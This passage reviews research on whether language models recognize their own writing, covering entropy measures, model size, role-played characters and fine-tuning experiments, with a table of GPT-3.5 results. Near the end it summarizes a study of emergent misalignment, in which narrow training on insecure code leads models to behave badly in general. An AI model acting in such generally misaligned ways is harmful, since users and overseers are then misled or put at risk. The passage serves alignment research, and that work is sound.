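The wider gap after reinforcement learning doesn't have to come from experience with the model's own output either. G. and Lindsey cite Park and colleagues, who found that common reinforcement learning algorithms can lower entropy even when the rewards are random. If lower entropy alone widens the gap, this stage may have taught the model nothing about its own writing.

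The OLMo experiment also has a weakness that the earlier comparison of five models avoided. The model's own text changes from one checkpoint to the next, while the other models' answers stay the same. A base model probably writes less orderly answers than an instruct model, which would make them harder for any model to predict. This difficulty might hide an advantage that the base checkpoint has on its own text. Measuring how well a different model predicts every checkpoint's answers would show how much of the change comes from the text itself.

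### Whether exposure is necessary

Ackerman and Panickssery argue that a model must have had prior exposure to its own text to recognize it. They were explaining models' explicit answers, while G. and Lindsey measured entropy, so the OLMo result need not contradict their claim. A model could become more confident on its own text without prior exposure and still need exposure to learn that such text is its own.

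A weaker version of the exposure argument could explain both findings. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write like its examples, so by the end of this stage it has been trained on thousands of texts that resemble its own output, all in the assistant's turn. The model could learn from these examples what its own answers look like, even though people or other models wrote them.

The evidence for the stronger version is weak, because the comparison between base and instruct Llama doesn't isolate the effect of exposure to the model's own output. The instruct model also learned to follow instructions and respond as an assistant, and either could have improved its answers. OLMo's checkpoints offer a better test. If the checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning can already identify its own text when asked, explicit recognition doesn't require training on the model's own output. If this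 ability appears only after reinforcement learning, Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation becomes much more likely.

### Larger models show a larger gap

G. and Lindsey measured the entropy gap in eleven instruct models in four size classes. The gap was absent or slightly reversed at about 2 billion parameters and grew with each size class, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

For every size of model tested, the comparison texts came from the same five models, all with at least 27 billion parameters. This could exaggerate the trend, because a very small model's own answers are probably less coherent than the comparison texts and so harder to predict. The tested models also come from different developers, so the best place to look for an effect of size alone is Qwen-2.5, the only family with a model in every size class.

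Explicit recognition may improve with size too. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct distinguished 20 of its own summaries from 20 human ones with 90% accuracy, far above the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3's accuracy on any dataset. But the tests used different summaries and scoring, and most of the much larger models that Bai and colleagues tested did poorly.

Both accounts predict that larger models will recognize their own text better. A larger model can make sharper predictions, which increases the difference in likelihood, and it can also represent finer differences in style.

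### Playing a character

The entropy effect doesn't seem to depend on recognizing the default assistant's style. When G. and Lindsey told all five models in their earlier comparison to play a pirate, and then a scientist, each model still had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

In a further experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote text as one of eight characters and read it as either the same character or a different one. Entropy was lower when the writer and reader were the same character, and lowest when both were the default assistant. Llama's base version showed a much weaker effect.

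The likelihood account explains the results for matching characters well, because the model reads the text under the same prompt it used to write it. G. and Lindsey attribute the assistant's extra advantage to familiarity, meaning how much the model was trained on that character. But more training also makes predictions sharper, so familiarity may not be a cause separate from likelihood.

Claims of authorship depend even more on character. When the model answered as the ordinary assistant, it assigned an 89% probability to having written the summaries it wrote as a librarian, but only 5% to those it wrote as a pirate, although the same network wrote both sets. The "self" in these answers is therefore closer to the assistant character than to the network.

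Asvin G. also had the model make these judgments in character. It claimed the summaries it had written as the same character with an average probability of 78%, and no other character claimed them with a higher probability. When two characters judged each other's summaries, the probabilities often differed widely. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 97%, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30%.

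Comparing the reader's entropy with the writer's doesn't predict these judgments for characters far from the assistant. A comparison with the assistant works better:

*A* = *H*(assistant reading the text) − *H*(character reading the text).

A high *A* means that the model makes more confident predictions on the text as the character than as the assistant. Asvin G. tried 22 other characters as the reference in place of the assistant. For seven of the eight characters furthest from the assistant, the assistant was among the three best of the 23 references.

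He suggests that the model performs something like a likelihood-ratio test, with the assistant as the alternative author. This would supply the second distribution that a good authorship test needs and raw perplexity lacks. But the evidence is only correlational and not very strong. A rule that used *A* for distant characters and the character's own entropy for close ones predicted new characters' judgments with a correlation of 0.47. A pirate character might also claim any text that sounds theatrical, and such text would tend to have a high *A* even if the model did not compare likelihoods.

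The proposal also doesn't cover the ordinary assistant, which most recognition studies test. In that case, *A* is always zero. Asvin G. tried using the base model as a reference for characters close to the assistant, but this worked poorly.

### Training models to recognize themselves

Training a model directly to recognize its own text produces much higher self-recognition scores than ordinary post-training. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick their own summary from a pair. As controls, they trained the same models to pick the longer summary or the one with more vowels. The table shows GPT-3.5's average confidence in its own summary in the paired format after each kind of training, where 0.5 is chance. Unless noted, the training and test examples came from the same dataset.

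| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSum | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Authorship, 2 examples | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Authorship, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Authorship, 500 articles | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Authorship, 500 articles from the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Picking the longer summary | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| Picking the summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Panickssery and colleagues report over 90% accuracy for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 after training, but the scores support this only for GPT-3.5. After training on 500 articles, Llama 2's average confidence in its own summaries ranged from 0.45 to 0.79.

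Training GPT-3.5 to count vowels raised its self-recognition score on XSum almost as much as training it to recognize its own text. The rapid gain from recognition training therefore may not mean that the model already had the information it needed and only had to learn from a couple of examples how to report it.

The CNN results show that a model can carry a surface rule over to the question of authorship. After learning to pick the longer summary, GPT-3.5 apparently kept picking it when asked which summary it had written, and was usually wrong. Picking the shorter summary would have scored about 0.83 on CNN, so length could account for much of the 0.96. Length can't account for everything the model learned, because the same rule would have scored about 0.43 on XSum, where the model trained on CNN reached 0.76.

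Training on pairs of texts transferred only partly to judging single texts. After training on XSum, GPT-3.5's relative confidence in its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.78 when compared with human summaries, but only from 0.50 to 0.52 when compared with GPT-4's. It rose from 0.51 to 0.60 when compared with Claude 2's, which were not in the training data.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of training to GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. Each model learned from 2,000 pairs to tell its own summaries from Claude's. Because all the other summaries came from Claude, a model can succeed by learning what Claude's summaries look like and choosing the other one, without any representation of its own style.

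Tagade and colleagues mainly studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Such training reduced self-recognition to about chance in all but one case. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 could no longer pick out its own summaries, even though it still usually identified itself correctly when asked who it was.

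Training GPT-4.1 to recognize its summaries before the harmful training reduced all four of the study's measures of misalignment. Training on correct advice or general knowledge reduced some measures and increased others. When Tagade and colleagues assigned the authorship labels at random, misalignment increased. They conclude that self-recognition training strengthens the model's aligned character. The results are some evidence that the training changes more than the model's ability to spot Claude's summaries, though training on random answers could be harmful in itself. Tagade and colleagues don't claim that success on the task amounts to self-knowledge.

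High scores after training show that the texts contain usable differences and that a model can learn to answer from them. Zhou and colleagues used classifiers to show that, in some models, this information was available without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning might connect this information to the answer, or it might build a new detector from the labeled examples. A fine-tuned model's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how the original model answered. Finding that out would require testing whether the model's answers depend on the same directions before and after training.
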